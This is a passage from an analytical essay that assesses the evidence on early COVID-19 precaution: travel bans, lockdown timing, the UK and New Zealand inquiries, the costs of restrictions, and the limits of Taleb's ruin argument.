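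A place could also keep deaths low in 2020 and still have many later. Vietnam's toll rose from 35 to more than 30,000 during 2021, when the Delta variant arrived before most people had received a vaccine. In New Zealand and Australia, the delay saved lives because the governments used it to vaccinate most adults before the virus spread widely. Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues report in *Covid-19 Inquiry* that both countries' excess mortality stayed low through 2024.

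### How much time a travel ban buys

If infections abroad double every T days, cutting travel by a fraction f delays any given number of imported cases by T × log₂(1/(1 − f)) days. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 4.2 days. At that speed, a 90% cut in travel delays imports by two weeks, and a 99% cut, which lets through a tenth as many travellers, delays them by four.

Their full model divided the world into more than 3,200 areas around transport hubs, linked them with daily flight and ground-travel data, and simulated infection within each one. They tuned it to the cases that other countries had detected in travellers from China. In the model, closing Wuhan on 23 January made no visible difference to the epidemic in the city and delayed it elsewhere in mainland China by only about three days, because the virus was already in many other cities. The closure cut the cases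 that other countries imported from mainland China by 77% in early February, but imports rose again within two or three weeks as infected people set out from Shanghai, Beijing and other cities.

Chinazzi and colleagues next simulated wider limits on travel to and from mainland China, with and without a fall in transmission inside the country. The table gives the number of cases a day that the rest of the world would have been importing from China by 1 March:

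| Cut in travel | Transmission unchanged | Transmission cut by 25% | Transmission cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 170 | 26 | Under 10 |
| 90% | 35 | 5 | Under 10 |

Cutting travel by 90% instead of 40% reduced imported cases about fivefold, and a modest fall in transmission reduced them more than sixfold. Together, the two changes reduced them 34-fold. Chinazzi and colleagues concluded that travel limits alone have only a modest effect, even at 90%. The note asked for less travel and less contact, so this result supports combining them but counts against governments that restricted only travel.

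Other studies of Wuhan's closure agree more closely than their main figures suggest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, estimated that without the travel ban China would have had 118% more cases over the following week. At a doubling time of 4.2 days, that is less than five days' growth, not far from a three-day delay. Tian and colleagues, in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, also concluded that the ban came too late to keep the virus out of other cities, 262 of which had cases within 28 days. They credited the combination of measures, including closing entertainment venues and banning gatherings, with preventing hundreds of thousands of infections.

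The timing of restrictions mattered, though. According to *Effect of Travel Restrictions of Wuhan City Against COVID-19*, closing Wuhan a week later would have raised the risk of spread from the city to the rest of China by about 65%, because people were travelling for the Spring Festival. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early modelling, reports that Chinese cities that acted before detecting their first case had fewer cases than those that acted afterwards. It also cites an estimate that limits on travel from China would delay the virus's arrival by about 11 days in Africa and nine in South America.

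Whether a border closure helps depends on how widely the virus is already spreading inside the country. Russell, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, compared expected imported cases with each country's own infections. With travel at its 2019 level, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries in May 2020. By September they would have made up 10% or less in 106 of 162 countries, because local epidemics had grown. By that reasoning, nearly every country outside China could have benefited from border limits in late January, when almost all their cases were imported.

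WHO's advice against travel limits had some research behind it, mostly on flu. One modelling study, summarised in *Lessons from past pandemics*, found that cutting air travel to Hong Kong from infected regions by 99% in 2009 would have delayed the peak of swine flu by up to two weeks. Limiting land travel too would have raised the delay to about three and a half weeks, but the epidemic would have been at most 10% smaller. The studies assumed that transmission at home would continue, so they are good evidence about a country that intends to let an epidemic run, but are of little use for judging one that intends to stop it, as Taiwan did.

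Evidence specific to Covid-19 was still weak after a year. Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies of travel measures for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, and 49 of them were modelling studies. The reviewers thought border restrictions might help, but were very uncertain about how much.

### Could the virus still have been stopped on 26 January?

Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that there had already been about 118,000 infections in Wuhan by 22 January (range 62,000 to 200,000) and about 7,500 in the rest of mainland China. They also estimated that infected travellers had carried the virus abroad about 101 times by 1 February (50 to 173), often undetected. To contain the virus worldwide, nearly every country receiving these travellers would have had to find them.

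Individual countries had a better chance, because many of the first infected arrivals did not start lasting outbreaks. Worobey, Pekar and colleagues investigated this using virus genomes in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (2020). A virus picks up mutations as it spreads, so scientists can arrange samples in a family tree and estimate when branches split. The first known American patient had flown home to Washington State from Wuhan on 15 January. When the researchers simulated epidemics descending from that patient, the resulting trees rarely resembled the one later found in the state, which suggests that the patient did not start the outbreak there. The first known German cluster, at a car-parts company in Bavaria, died out after health officials traced and isolated its 16 cases.

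Later arrivals from China started the first lasting outbreaks in Italy and Washington State. Worobey and colleagues concluded that intensive testing and contact tracing could have kept the virus from becoming established in either place. If they are right, on 26 January there was still time to act, though less in Italy, where the virus had been spreading for weeks before doctors found it.

Norman and colleagues were right that speed mattered, but the Bavarian cluster was ended by isolation and contact tracing, methods they expected mass infection to overwhelm. In late January, infections outside China were still few enough to trace, which was the main reason to hurry.

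A government that wanted to keep the virus out would soon have had to restrict travel from countries other than China. In *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK*, du Plessis, McCrone and colleagues (2021) identified more than 1,000 separate introductions of the virus that went on to spread in Britain. Most came from Spain, France and Italy and hardly any from China, so a British ban on flights from China would have stopped almost none of them.

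### What a week was worth

In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) used phone-location data to model travel between Chinese cities and contact within them. They estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had acted one week earlier, 86% fewer with two weeks and 95% fewer with three. They also estimated that finding and isolating patients early had prevented more infections than travel limits or reduced contact had.

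These percentages mostly restate how fast the virus was growing. If infections triple in a week, measures that begin a week earlier leave about a third as many infections, and measures that begin two weeks earlier leave about a ninth. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that starting voluntary distancing and lockdown a week earlier in England would have cut confirmed cases by 74% by 1 June 2020, and two weeks earlier by 93%. The first week leaves 26% of cases, and the second leaves about 26% of those, or 7% of the original total. Such studies are a sound guide to the effect of delay if the measures work, but they assume that the measures work as well early as they did late.

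Comparing regions that locked down on the same day avoids some of these assumptions. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that the epidemic in London and the South East began about two weeks before the rest of England's, so the national lockdown began at a later stage of their epidemic. By December about 22% of Londoners had been infected, compared with 8% of people in the South West. London also had a higher death rate than the country as a whole in the first wave, even though its population is younger. Crowding probably explains part of the difference.

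### Britain's "lost month"

The most thorough official verdict on delay is Britain's. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the findings of its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, who called the response by the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland "too little, too late".

Hallett wrote in *Module 2 Report* that "February 2020 was a lost month." By then scientific advisers knew that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had spread beyond China. Governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case, and it was becoming clear that the testing and tracing system could not cope. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* adds that the Cabinet did not meet during the school half-term break and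 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meeting of the emergency committee. The BBC reported that the Inquiry also faulted Whitty for not wanting Britain to be the first country to abandon containment before WHO accepted that there was a pandemic.

On 16 March the government advised people with symptoms and their households to isolate and everybody else to reduce contact. It ordered a lockdown a week later. Hallett concluded that if the advisory measures had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. She also concluded that if the lockdown had come a week earlier, there would have been 48% fewer deaths in England up to 1 July, a reduction of about 23,000. She did not think the lockdown was a mistake, because by 23 March the four governments had left themselves no alternative.

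Hallett applied the same reasoning to the autumn. She found that Scotland used strict local measures quickly, saw cases rise more gradually than the rest of the UK, and avoided a national lockdown then. Wales acted too late and had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. In Northern Ireland, a one-week lapse in restrictions coincided with a 25% rise in cases. The four nations have similar health systems and open borders between them, so comparing them is fairer than comparing Taiwan with Italy, though four nations are still a very small sample.

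### Where the 23,000 came from

The figure comes from the model by Knock and colleagues, a team that included Ferguson. They simulated infection by age group in seven English regions, modelled hospitals and care homes separately, and fitted the results to deaths, hospital admissions, swab tests and antibody surveys. They then reran the epidemic with the measures introduced a week earlier or a week later. The first wave killed an estimated 48,600 people. Acting a week earlier reduced the simulated toll to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, or about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. Acting a week later raised it to 132,800. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. Some of the 23,000 deaths avoided by July might therefore only have been postponed.

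The Inquiry's executive summary left out that range and stated that modelling "has established" the reduction. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics regulator, warned in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstated confidence in the 48% figure and could mislead the public. When the regulator asked Ferguson about the model, he confirmed that it moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier, whereas the summary had mentioned only the lockdown.

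The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive" and did not reflect the uncertainty in all modelling. He pointed out that the main report had said more cautiously that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He stood by the Inquiry's overall finding that locking down a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, because it rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

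Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who had long criticised lockdowns, objected to more than the wording. On the day the report came out, they complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that the report took premises at face value and ignored alternative explanations. In February they criticised the 23,000 figure, and Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, quotes them as writing that scenario models "are not predictions". They argued that the model combined the effects of law and of voluntary caution, and the regulator's letter supports this. They also said, wrongly, that the modelling had not appeared as a peer-reviewed study. *Science Translational Medicine* had published it in July 2021.

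Heneghan and Jefferson's main argument, in their March 2026 essay *When the Curve Turned*, is that British infections peaked before the lockdown. Deaths peaked on 8 April, and infection takes about three weeks to kill, so they reason that infections must have peaked in mid-March. Three weeks before 8 April is 18 March. The method is rough because the delay between infection and death varies widely between people, but more careful work points the same way.

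Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, estimated daily fatal infections from daily deaths, allowing for the full range of times from infection to death. In England, infections seemed to be falling before each lockdown. A random-sample survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started gave a similar result for the first wave. Across ten European countries, only the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one coincided with the point when infections began to fall.

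Wood and colleagues also found a reason why Knock's model had shown infections rising until the eve of lockdown. The model allowed the trend in contact to change only at 12 dates, chosen to match government interventions. When they let contact vary more freely and changed several other assumptions, the peak in infections moved to before the lockdown. They accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster, but they object to the belief that infections would have kept rising without them.

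Acting earlier could still have achieved a lot even if Wood and colleagues are right about the peak. The model moved all the measures earlier, including the advice of 16 March, so the estimated saving could hold even if the advice had most of the effect. The estimate's weak point is that people may have cut their contacts because of news from Italy and the first British deaths, rather than because the government asked them to. A request on 9 March might then have changed behaviour less than the same request did on 16 March. No model can determine this from data on what people actually did.

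David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, made a broader objection in UnHerd (2025). He cited a study in *Health Economics* which found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths, and a review which estimated that lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. He also pointed to Sweden, which never locked down and had one of western Europe's lowest excess death rates. Studies of this kind have trouble separating cause from effect, because governments often impose the strictest rules where the outbreak is worst. Sweden's ranking also depends on the period, since its record over several years is good but by the end of 2020 it had about ten times as many Covid-19 deaths per head as Norway. Swedes also reduced contact voluntarily, so their experience is better evidence about the effect of compulsory rules than about the effect of distancing itself.

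### Lives saved in New Zealand

New Zealand's lockdown began on 25 March, two days after Britain's, but the virus had spread much less there. New Zealand had about 200 known cases and no deaths, while Britain had more than 6,000 cases and over 300 deaths. With so few infections, a strict lockdown could bring local transmission to zero within weeks, and quarantine at the border then kept it there for most of the next year. This policy is known as elimination.

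New Zealand's Royal Commission reviewed the response in two phases. Its second report, *Whitiki Aotearoa* (2026), found that elimination had "achieved its goal of saving many lives", as quoted by Baker and colleagues. The Commission noted that New Zealand had spent less time in lockdown than many other countries. According to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026), both phases found that the country had been poorly prepared but that its early strategy had saved lives. The second phase criticized how the government left that strategy, which concerns the strategy's drawbacks.

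At Italy's rate of excess deaths in 2020, New Zealand, with 5.1 million people, would have lost about 8,600. It had 25 deaths. New Zealand might have done better than Italy under any policy because it was remote and had advance warning, but the gap is large enough that its policy could also have saved many lives. Baker, who publicly argued for elimination from early on, thinks the country now needs a way to close its borders rapidly once a new disease passes a set threshold of infectiousness and severity.

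### The note's advice and the lockdowns of March

Norman and colleagues wanted governments to limit movement and contact while infections were few, so Britain's lockdown is a poor test of their advice. It began eight weeks after the note, when more than a thousand introductions of the virus were already spreading. Whether Britain needed a lockdown by then is a separate question from whether milder measures in February would have been worthwhile. If Hallett is right that such measures might have avoided a lockdown, early precaution could have meant less restriction over the year. The English timing study also supports this, estimating that acting a week earlier would have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

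Mongolia came closest to following the note. It closed schools and its road border with China within days of 26 January, without waiting to learn how deadly the virus was. It had no known local transmission until November. Vietnam's cordon around a single commune is a good example of the "collective boundaries" the note recommended. These cases show that even poorer countries with a land border could follow the advice.

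The evidence is weaker for the priority that Norman and colleagues gave to reducing connectivity over tracing. Italy and the United States reduced their connections with China early and were still overwhelmed, while South Korea kept most of its connections and relied on testing and tracing. Taiwan and Vietnam combined border limits with quarantine for arrivals and tracing of every case's contacts. The border limits kept cases few enough for tracing to work, and tracing caught the infections that got past the border. A government would have needed both measures, but the note includes only the border limits.

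## What did precaution cost, and does the ruin argument say when to stop?

Norman and colleagues conceded that reducing mobility "will cost something" but gave no figure. In January 2020 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year. It shrank by about 3%, a gap worth more than $5 trillion. But that sum covers the whole pandemic, including work missed through illness and restaurant meals people skipped out of fear. To judge precaution, we need to know how much of the damage the restrictions caused.

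### What the orders themselves cost

Two studies from 2020 separated the effects of government orders from those of voluntary caution. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago used phone records to count customer visits to more than two million American businesses, comparing neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, and legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of that. Adam Sheridan and colleagues used bank data to compare Denmark, which closed many businesses, with Sweden, which closed few. Spending dropped by 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden.

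On these figures, the orders caused roughly an eighth of the immediate loss. The share may have been larger later, when people were less afraid but the rules remained, and it was probably much larger in countries where few people could work from home. India locked down on 24 March 2020 with four hours' notice, when it had about 500 confirmed cases. More than ten million migrant workers returned to their home states, many of them on foot, and output in the next quarter was about 24% lower than a year earlier. India had acted early by its case count, so acting early does not by itself keep the economic loss small.

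The finding about voluntary caution is also a problem for critics of lockdowns. Allen (2021), in *Covid Lockdown Cost/Benefits*, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that lockdowns had at best a marginal effect on deaths, partly because people were already behaving as if under lockdown. If so, lockdowns can't have caused most of the lost business either. Allen's other explanation, that people disobeyed the rules, is consistent with lockdowns having high costs and few benefits.

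School closures are different, because parents could not choose to send a child to a closed school. Between 2018 and 2022 the average maths score of 15-year-olds in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by about 15 points, which the OECD equates to three-quarters of a year's learning. Maciej Jakubowski and colleagues (2025) estimated a loss of about seven months of learning and found that pupils lost more where schools had closed for longer. Closures don't explain all of the fall, since Sweden kept most schools for under-16s open and its maths score still fell by 21 points. Taiwan, which kept the virus out and kept its schools open for most of the period, gained 16 points.

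The loss of liberty came entirely from government orders, and nobody has a good way to price it. For about 20 months, Australia stopped its citizens from leaving without permission, and Melbourne spent 262 days in lockdown. In 2022 New Zealand's High Court ruled that, for part of 2021, the lottery for places in border quarantine had unjustifiably limited citizens' right to come home.

Trust also fell, though the cause is harder to identify. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in late 2023 and 76% a year later. During those years Americans also argued about masks, vaccines and the virus's origin, and held a presidential election. New Zealand's Royal Commission heard from people angry about restrictions and vaccine mandates. In *Whītiki Aotearoa*, it wrote that some people "lost all faith in government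 and other institutions" and remain hostile to them.

### Worst case for the virus, best case for the lockdown

Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine who now directs the US National Institutes of Health, called the misuse of the precautionary principle perhaps the worst mistake of the pandemic. In Collateral Global's *Editor's Note*, he argued that officials had assumed the worst about the virus and the best about lockdowns. In his view, applying the principle consistently would have meant assuming the worst about both. Officials would then have faced a possible catastrophe whether or not they locked down, with no way to choose, so he thought they should have used other methods of managing risk.

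The economist Donald Boudreaux had made a similar argument that spring in Cafe Hayek's *The Precautionary Principle Devours Itself* (2021). He wrote that if the possibility of enormous harm from Covid-19 justifies ignoring the damage from lockdowns, the same reasoning justifies ignoring the damage from Covid-19, since lockdowns could also do enormous harm. In *More on the Precautionary Principle Devouring Itself* (2021), he added that months of global lockdown were also unprecedented. Zeb Jamrozik, an infectious-disease ethicist, told The New Atlantis that the world's response had been "an abuse of the precautionary principle".

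Their logic is sound, and Stefánsson had used it against the same kind of reasoning in 2020. Bhattacharya's account of what officials believed is less accurate. He wrote that experts told governments to act as if 2% or 3% of infected people would die, but British planners had settled on about 1%. Not everyone ignored the harms of lockdowns, since the Wyoming economists had estimated the cost of distancing. But officials did neglect them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that none of Britain's four governments had looked hard enough at the effects of lockdown on jobs, vulnerable people and schoolchildren.

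Bhattacharya had himself been too hopeful about the virus. In March 2020 he co-wrote a *Wall Street Journal* article suggesting that it might kill only 20,000 to 40,000 Americans, but more than a million died. In Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025), the political scientist Stephen Macedo defended the estimate as a speculative low-end figure in an article that mainly argued for better data.

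Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb have a partial answer to the symmetry argument, which is that a government can lift a travel ban but can't undo the spread of a virus. This is a good reason to restrict first in the opening weeks, but it weakens every month because bankruptcies and missed schooling are hard to reverse too.

Bhattacharya's complaint about timing is therefore stronger than his complaint about symmetry. He wrote that governments kept the restrictions, and even tightened them, after the worst assumptions about the virus had proved wrong. The January note does not cover what officials should do as they learn more.

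In August 2021, Bhattacharya and Boudreaux (2021) criticized the policy of keeping Covid-19 out altogether in *Eradication of Covid Is a Dangerous and Expensive Fantasy*. They pointed out that smallpox was the only human disease people had deliberately eradicated, and that this took decades of cooperation and a vaccine that blocked infection well. The Covid-19 vaccines blocked infection less well, and animals could carry the coronavirus. They were right that it could not be eradicated. But New Zealand needed to keep it out only until people were vaccinated, and only about a fifth of the population had received both doses when the article appeared. Opening the border then would have let the virus reach most people before the vaccine did.

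### *In Covid's Wake*

Macedo and Frances Lee, both of Princeton, made the best-known academic case against the restrictions in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that experts abandoned their own earlier doubts about such measures, copied China's lockdown without good evidence and ignored the costs. Lee told Undark that epidemiologists' views were a poor guide for everyone else, partly because highly educated people could stay at home far more easily than others.

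Lee relies on a 2019 WHO report that found weak evidence for most measures and advised against ever using contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people or border closures. The report was about influenza, which usually passes from person to person faster than the original coronavirus did and so leaves less time for tracing. Taiwan used all three measures successfully in 2020. Experts were right to change their minds about these measures, although the report does show that they did so quickly.

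The book's central evidence is a comparison of American states. Democratic-led states generally kept restrictions for longer, yet Macedo and Lee found no clear difference in Covid-19 deaths before vaccines arrived. According to the Claremont Review of Books, they think the official strategy "presuppose[d] the impossible" by assuming that the United States could suppress the virus. Lee was more careful in the interview and said of the measures, "We can't say that they didn't have an effect." Thomas Bollyky, who led one of the studies they cite, objected that the measures were designed to reduce infections and had done so.

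The legal scholar Wendy Parmet (2026), in *Reflections and Revisionism*, accepts that the measures did heavy economic, social and personal harm and were less effective than many had hoped. But she argues that comparisons between states don't account for infections that cross state lines or for whether people obeyed the rules. Parmet is not a neutral reviewer, because she helped write an open letter that the book criticises. She cites a study by the economist Christopher Ruhm, who estimated that if every state had copied the ten strictest, the country would have had 10% to 21% fewer excess deaths over two years. Ruhm also thought that closing schools had probably done little good and great harm.

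Ruhm's result suggests that the choice of measures mattered as much as how strict they were. Parmet notes that many states reopened bars and restaurants before schools, against the advice of many public health experts. Nevada let casinos reopen while still restricting church services. A government that compared its measures by cost and likely benefit would have had trouble defending either decision, but the ruin argument doesn't require that comparison.

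Macedo and Lee want evidence that a restriction works before officials impose it, while Taleb wants evidence that inaction is safe. Taleb's rule makes more sense in the first weeks of an unknown disease, when a trial of border controls would finish too late to be useful. After a year of closed schools, officials had had time to gather evidence and could reasonably be expected to produce it.

### The price of being late

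Bhattacharya could have agreed with much of what Taleb and colleagues said about lockdowns in July 2020. They called lockdowns "drastic shotgun measures" that governments were forced into because they had neglected border monitoring, quarantine for travellers and limits on superspreading events. They said lockdowns could help for a while, "especially in the very early stages", by making cases easier to trace and allowing time to understand the disease, but could also do lasting damage and restrict personal freedom too much.

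They also rejected the idea that governments were choosing between health and the economy. An uncontrolled outbreak fills hospitals, delays other patients' treatment and keeps people away from work. Taleb and colleagues blamed part of the economic damage on businesses with no slack. Their rule of thumb was that a 15% fall in revenue is enough to close a New York restaurant for good.

The Scandinavian spending figures and the national accounts for 2020 both support them on voluntary caution. Taiwan's economy grew by about 3% and Vietnam's by nearly as much, while Italy's shrank by about 9% and Britain's by about 10%. Electronics exports helped Taiwan, so the virus did not cause all of the gap. Still, no country in this group had to accept more deaths to protect its output.

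Delaying infections also had a medical benefit. Taleb and colleagues predicted that under Sweden's approach, some patients would die whom doctors could have saved a few months later. A British trial had just shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Anyone who caught the virus in July instead of March had a better chance of receiving the drug.

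This defence works well for Britain and Italy, which acted late, and it matches the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's verdict on delay. It works less well for New Zealand, which avoided a long lockdown in 2020 but kept its border closed to most foreigners for about two years. A country that keeps the virus out while it spreads everywhere else has a population with no immunity, so it must keep its border controls until something changes.

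Taleb and colleagues do have a model for lasting border control. They point out that for centuries travellers had to wait in quarantine stations at Mediterranean ports and on the border between the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, ordinary travellers for nine days and merchants for fifteen. They argue that economies adapted, but those economies had few travellers by modern standards. New Zealand had about seven million arrivals in 2019, counting returning residents, and its quarantine hotels handled only about 230,000 people in two years. Foreign tourists' spending there fell by more than 90%, or about NZ$16 billion, in the year to March 2021. Some of those tourists would have stayed away anyway, and New Zealanders spent at home some of what they would have spent abroad, but a modern country can't quarantine every traveller and keep its usual level of travel.

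### When does the ruin argument stop applying?

Taleb and colleagues rejected the idea that precaution should end once people understand the disease. The size of a pandemic might change, they wrote, but its "tail properties will remain invariant". They compared relaxing precautions to an airline cutting safety checks because few planes had crashed lately.

That is true of pandemics as a class, because learning about one virus doesn't make the next unknown one less dangerous, but it isn't true of a particular virus. If 80% of the world's 7.8 billion people had caught this one and 1% of them had died, the toll would have been about 62 million. That would have been one of the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of humanity would have survived. Once scientists knew the infection fatality rate was near 1%, they could rule out most of the extreme outcomes that had seemed possible in January.

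Taleb and colleagues hold that precaution overrides cost-benefit analysis only where ruin is possible. If the estimate that Ferguson's team published on 10 February 2020 was good enough to rule out ruin, the override had ended before any Western country locked down. Taleb and colleagues could reply that the virus might mutate or that mass illness might bring down society in some other way. The worry about mutation was reasonable, as Delta showed. But no amount of evidence could remove it entirely, so a rule that applied until nobody could imagine a route to ruin would never end.

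Ordinary analysis can give an end point. Suppose a country has kept the virus out. Let D be the expected deaths if it opens now, d the expected deaths if it opens after vaccinating its people, and h the chance that vaccination is finished in any given month. Each month of waiting saves h × (D − d) lives on average, and waiting is worthwhile as long as those lives are worth more than the month's restrictions cost.

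If 80% of New Zealand's 5.1 million people had caught the virus unvaccinated and 0.9% of those had died, D would have been about 37,000, although people would have lowered it by cutting their contacts. For d we can use 5,500, the number of deaths that *Whītiki Aotearoa* estimates Covid-19 had caused or contributed to by January 2024. As of March 2020, the fastest vaccine ever developed had taken about four years, which suggests an h of about 2% a month, so each month of waiting saved about 630 lives. In November 2020, after trials had shown that two vaccines worked very well, 10% a month would have been a fair guess, which raises the saving to about 3,150. Once nearly everyone willing to be vaccinated has been, D and d are almost equal and waiting saves very few lives.

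The case for a closed border grew stronger during 2020 and mostly disappeared after vaccination. The ruin argument doesn't account for the vaccine, the cost of another month of closure, or the difference between opening now and opening later. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb never mentioned vaccines in the note, even though, once the virus had spread worldwide, closing a border only "temporarily" depended on a vaccine arriving.

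### New Zealand opens late

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that when Britain's four governments entered the first lockdown, none had a strategy for when or how to leave it. They also paid too little attention to the possibility of a second wave. New Zealand made a similar mistake despite having far more time to plan.

New Zealand had almost no local transmission for most of the time between June 2020 and August 2021. The Royal Commission's first report, quoted by The Spinoff, found that this "breathing room" was "not used to best effect", because officials did not prepare a way out of elimination or plan for new variants. When Delta reached Auckland in August 2021, officials had no alternative ready, and the city was in lockdown for 107 days.

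According to RNZ's summary, the Commission's second report found that officials should have begun work on a suppression strategy much earlier in 2021 and that the Auckland lockdown lasted longer than necessary. Chris Hipkins, the Covid-19 response minister at the time, later told reporters, "We lost the room in Auckland," according to Shepparton News. About 90% of eligible New Zealanders had received two doses by mid-December 2021, but the country didn't fully reopen its border until the end of July 2022. It spent part of that time giving booster doses against Omicron.

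Success made it harder to decide when to stop. A health minister in a country with no Covid-19 can expect praise for every month without deaths and blame for the first deaths after reopening, while the harm to travel companies and separated families attracts less attention. The Commission recommended that any future government present elimination as temporary from the start. It also wanted strategies to cover several scenarios, such as a new strain, and to identify the trade-offs in each. A minister would then find it easier to end elimination, because the public would have heard the conditions for ending it in advance.

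The second report also criticised the government's spending. According to RNZ, the Commission found that the government spent about half of the NZ$60 billion Covid-19 recovery fund on things unrelated to the pandemic. That spending was a cost of how the government behaved during the emergency, not of elimination.

### China opens all at once

China kept its zero-Covid policy for about a year longer than New Zealand. Omicron made the policy much more expensive. Shanghai, a city of about 25 million, spent roughly two months in lockdown in the spring of 2022, and China's economy grew by 3% that year against a target of around 5.5%. After street protests in late November, the government dropped most of its restrictions on 7 December.

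It did so in winter, when only about 40% of people aged 80 or over had received a booster dose. China had also seen the risk in Hong Kong, a city of 7.4 million, where Omicron had killed about 9,000 people earlier that year. Most of them were older people who had not been fully vaccinated.

Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospital in the five weeks after the change. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Network Open*, combined obituaries from three Chinese universities with online searches for terms related to death. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in December and January, with a range of 0.71 to 4.43 million. University staff may not resemble the rest of the country, which is one reason for the wide range.

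The central estimate is about 1,300 deaths per million people, not far below Italy's excess deaths per million in all of 2020. It is still well under half the American Covid-19 toll per head, so three years of elimination had probably saved many lives despite the deaths when it ended. But a large share of the deaths in those two months were avoidable. China had two years to vaccinate its oldest people while elimination held, and its government used too little of that time to prepare for reopening. It could also have reopened in stages and in a warmer season.

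### What the authors said about later choices

Bar-Yam went furthest in advocating elimination. In *USA Today* in March 2020, he called for an immediate five-week national lockdown. His institute later published a roadmap to eliminating Covid-19 "in 5-6 Weeks" and a similar proposal for India. Its website lists both alongside the note.

Whether six weeks is enough depends on how many infections a country has when the lockdown starts. Suppose a strict lockdown lowers the reproduction number to 0.5, so that each round of infection is half the size of the last, and a round takes six and a half days. After six weeks, about 1% of the infections remain. A country that starts with 500 infections has about six left and can trace them, but one that starts with 100,000 still has more than 1,000. The plan was realistic for New Zealand in March 2020 but much less so for the United States, unless the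 country sealed off and reopened one region at a time.

Taleb put more emphasis on masks, which the January note doesn't mention. In July 2020 he and his co-authors wrote that most of the trillions spent on the pandemic could have been saved if authorities had understood how masks work. *The Decline and Fall of Nassim Taleb*, a hostile post on the blog Hennessy's View, quotes him telling *The New Yorker* that with masks in late January, "we could have saved ourselves the stimulus".

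He reasons that the effects of two masks multiply. If a mask blocks half of the virus on the way out and half on the way in, only a quarter as much passes between two people wearing masks. If risk falls in proportion, a reproduction number of 2.6 drops to 0.65. But people take masks off at home and to eat. In a large trial in Bangladesh, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Masks were cheap and worth trying early, but this result falls far short of supporting a claim about saving trillions.

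Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo wrote the July 2020 paper without Norman, so its views on lockdowns and masks are theirs. Norman's joint work, the January note and the essay on the ethics of precaution, is about the start of an epidemic.

Vaccines show how little the framework settles later in a pandemic. The 2014 paper, which all three signed, put vaccination outside the precautionary principle. This fits their test, because a vaccine injury does not spread from person to person. Someone who accepts this test could still worry about giving a new product to billions of people within a year, since any unknown harm would appear everywhere at once. Answering that worry requires evidence from trials and safety monitoring, which the ruin argument can't supply.

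The ruin argument applies even less to vaccine mandates. RNZ reported that New Zealand's health ministry received advice against requiring two doses for 12- to 17-year-olds, because of the risk of heart inflammation, but that the requirement continued. Neither the inflammation nor Covid-19 in a healthy teenager threatened anything like ruin. To choose well, ministers had to compare two small risks for one age group and consider how much the second dose protected other people.

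## How much can one correct alarm show?

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb called for drastic precaution when the coronavirus had killed 56 people, and it went on to kill millions. This is weaker evidence for their way of deciding than it looks, partly because people give a decision too much credit when it turns out well.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge a series of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy by five years but killed 8% of patients. His doctor chose to operate. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues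 (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may be a clue that the decision maker overlooked something. We hardly need that clue for the January note, because Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb published their reasons. We can also learn about the odds from the outcomes of similar decisions, as we can learn how many cards in an unknown deck are red by drawing from it, but the coronavirus gives us only one outcome.

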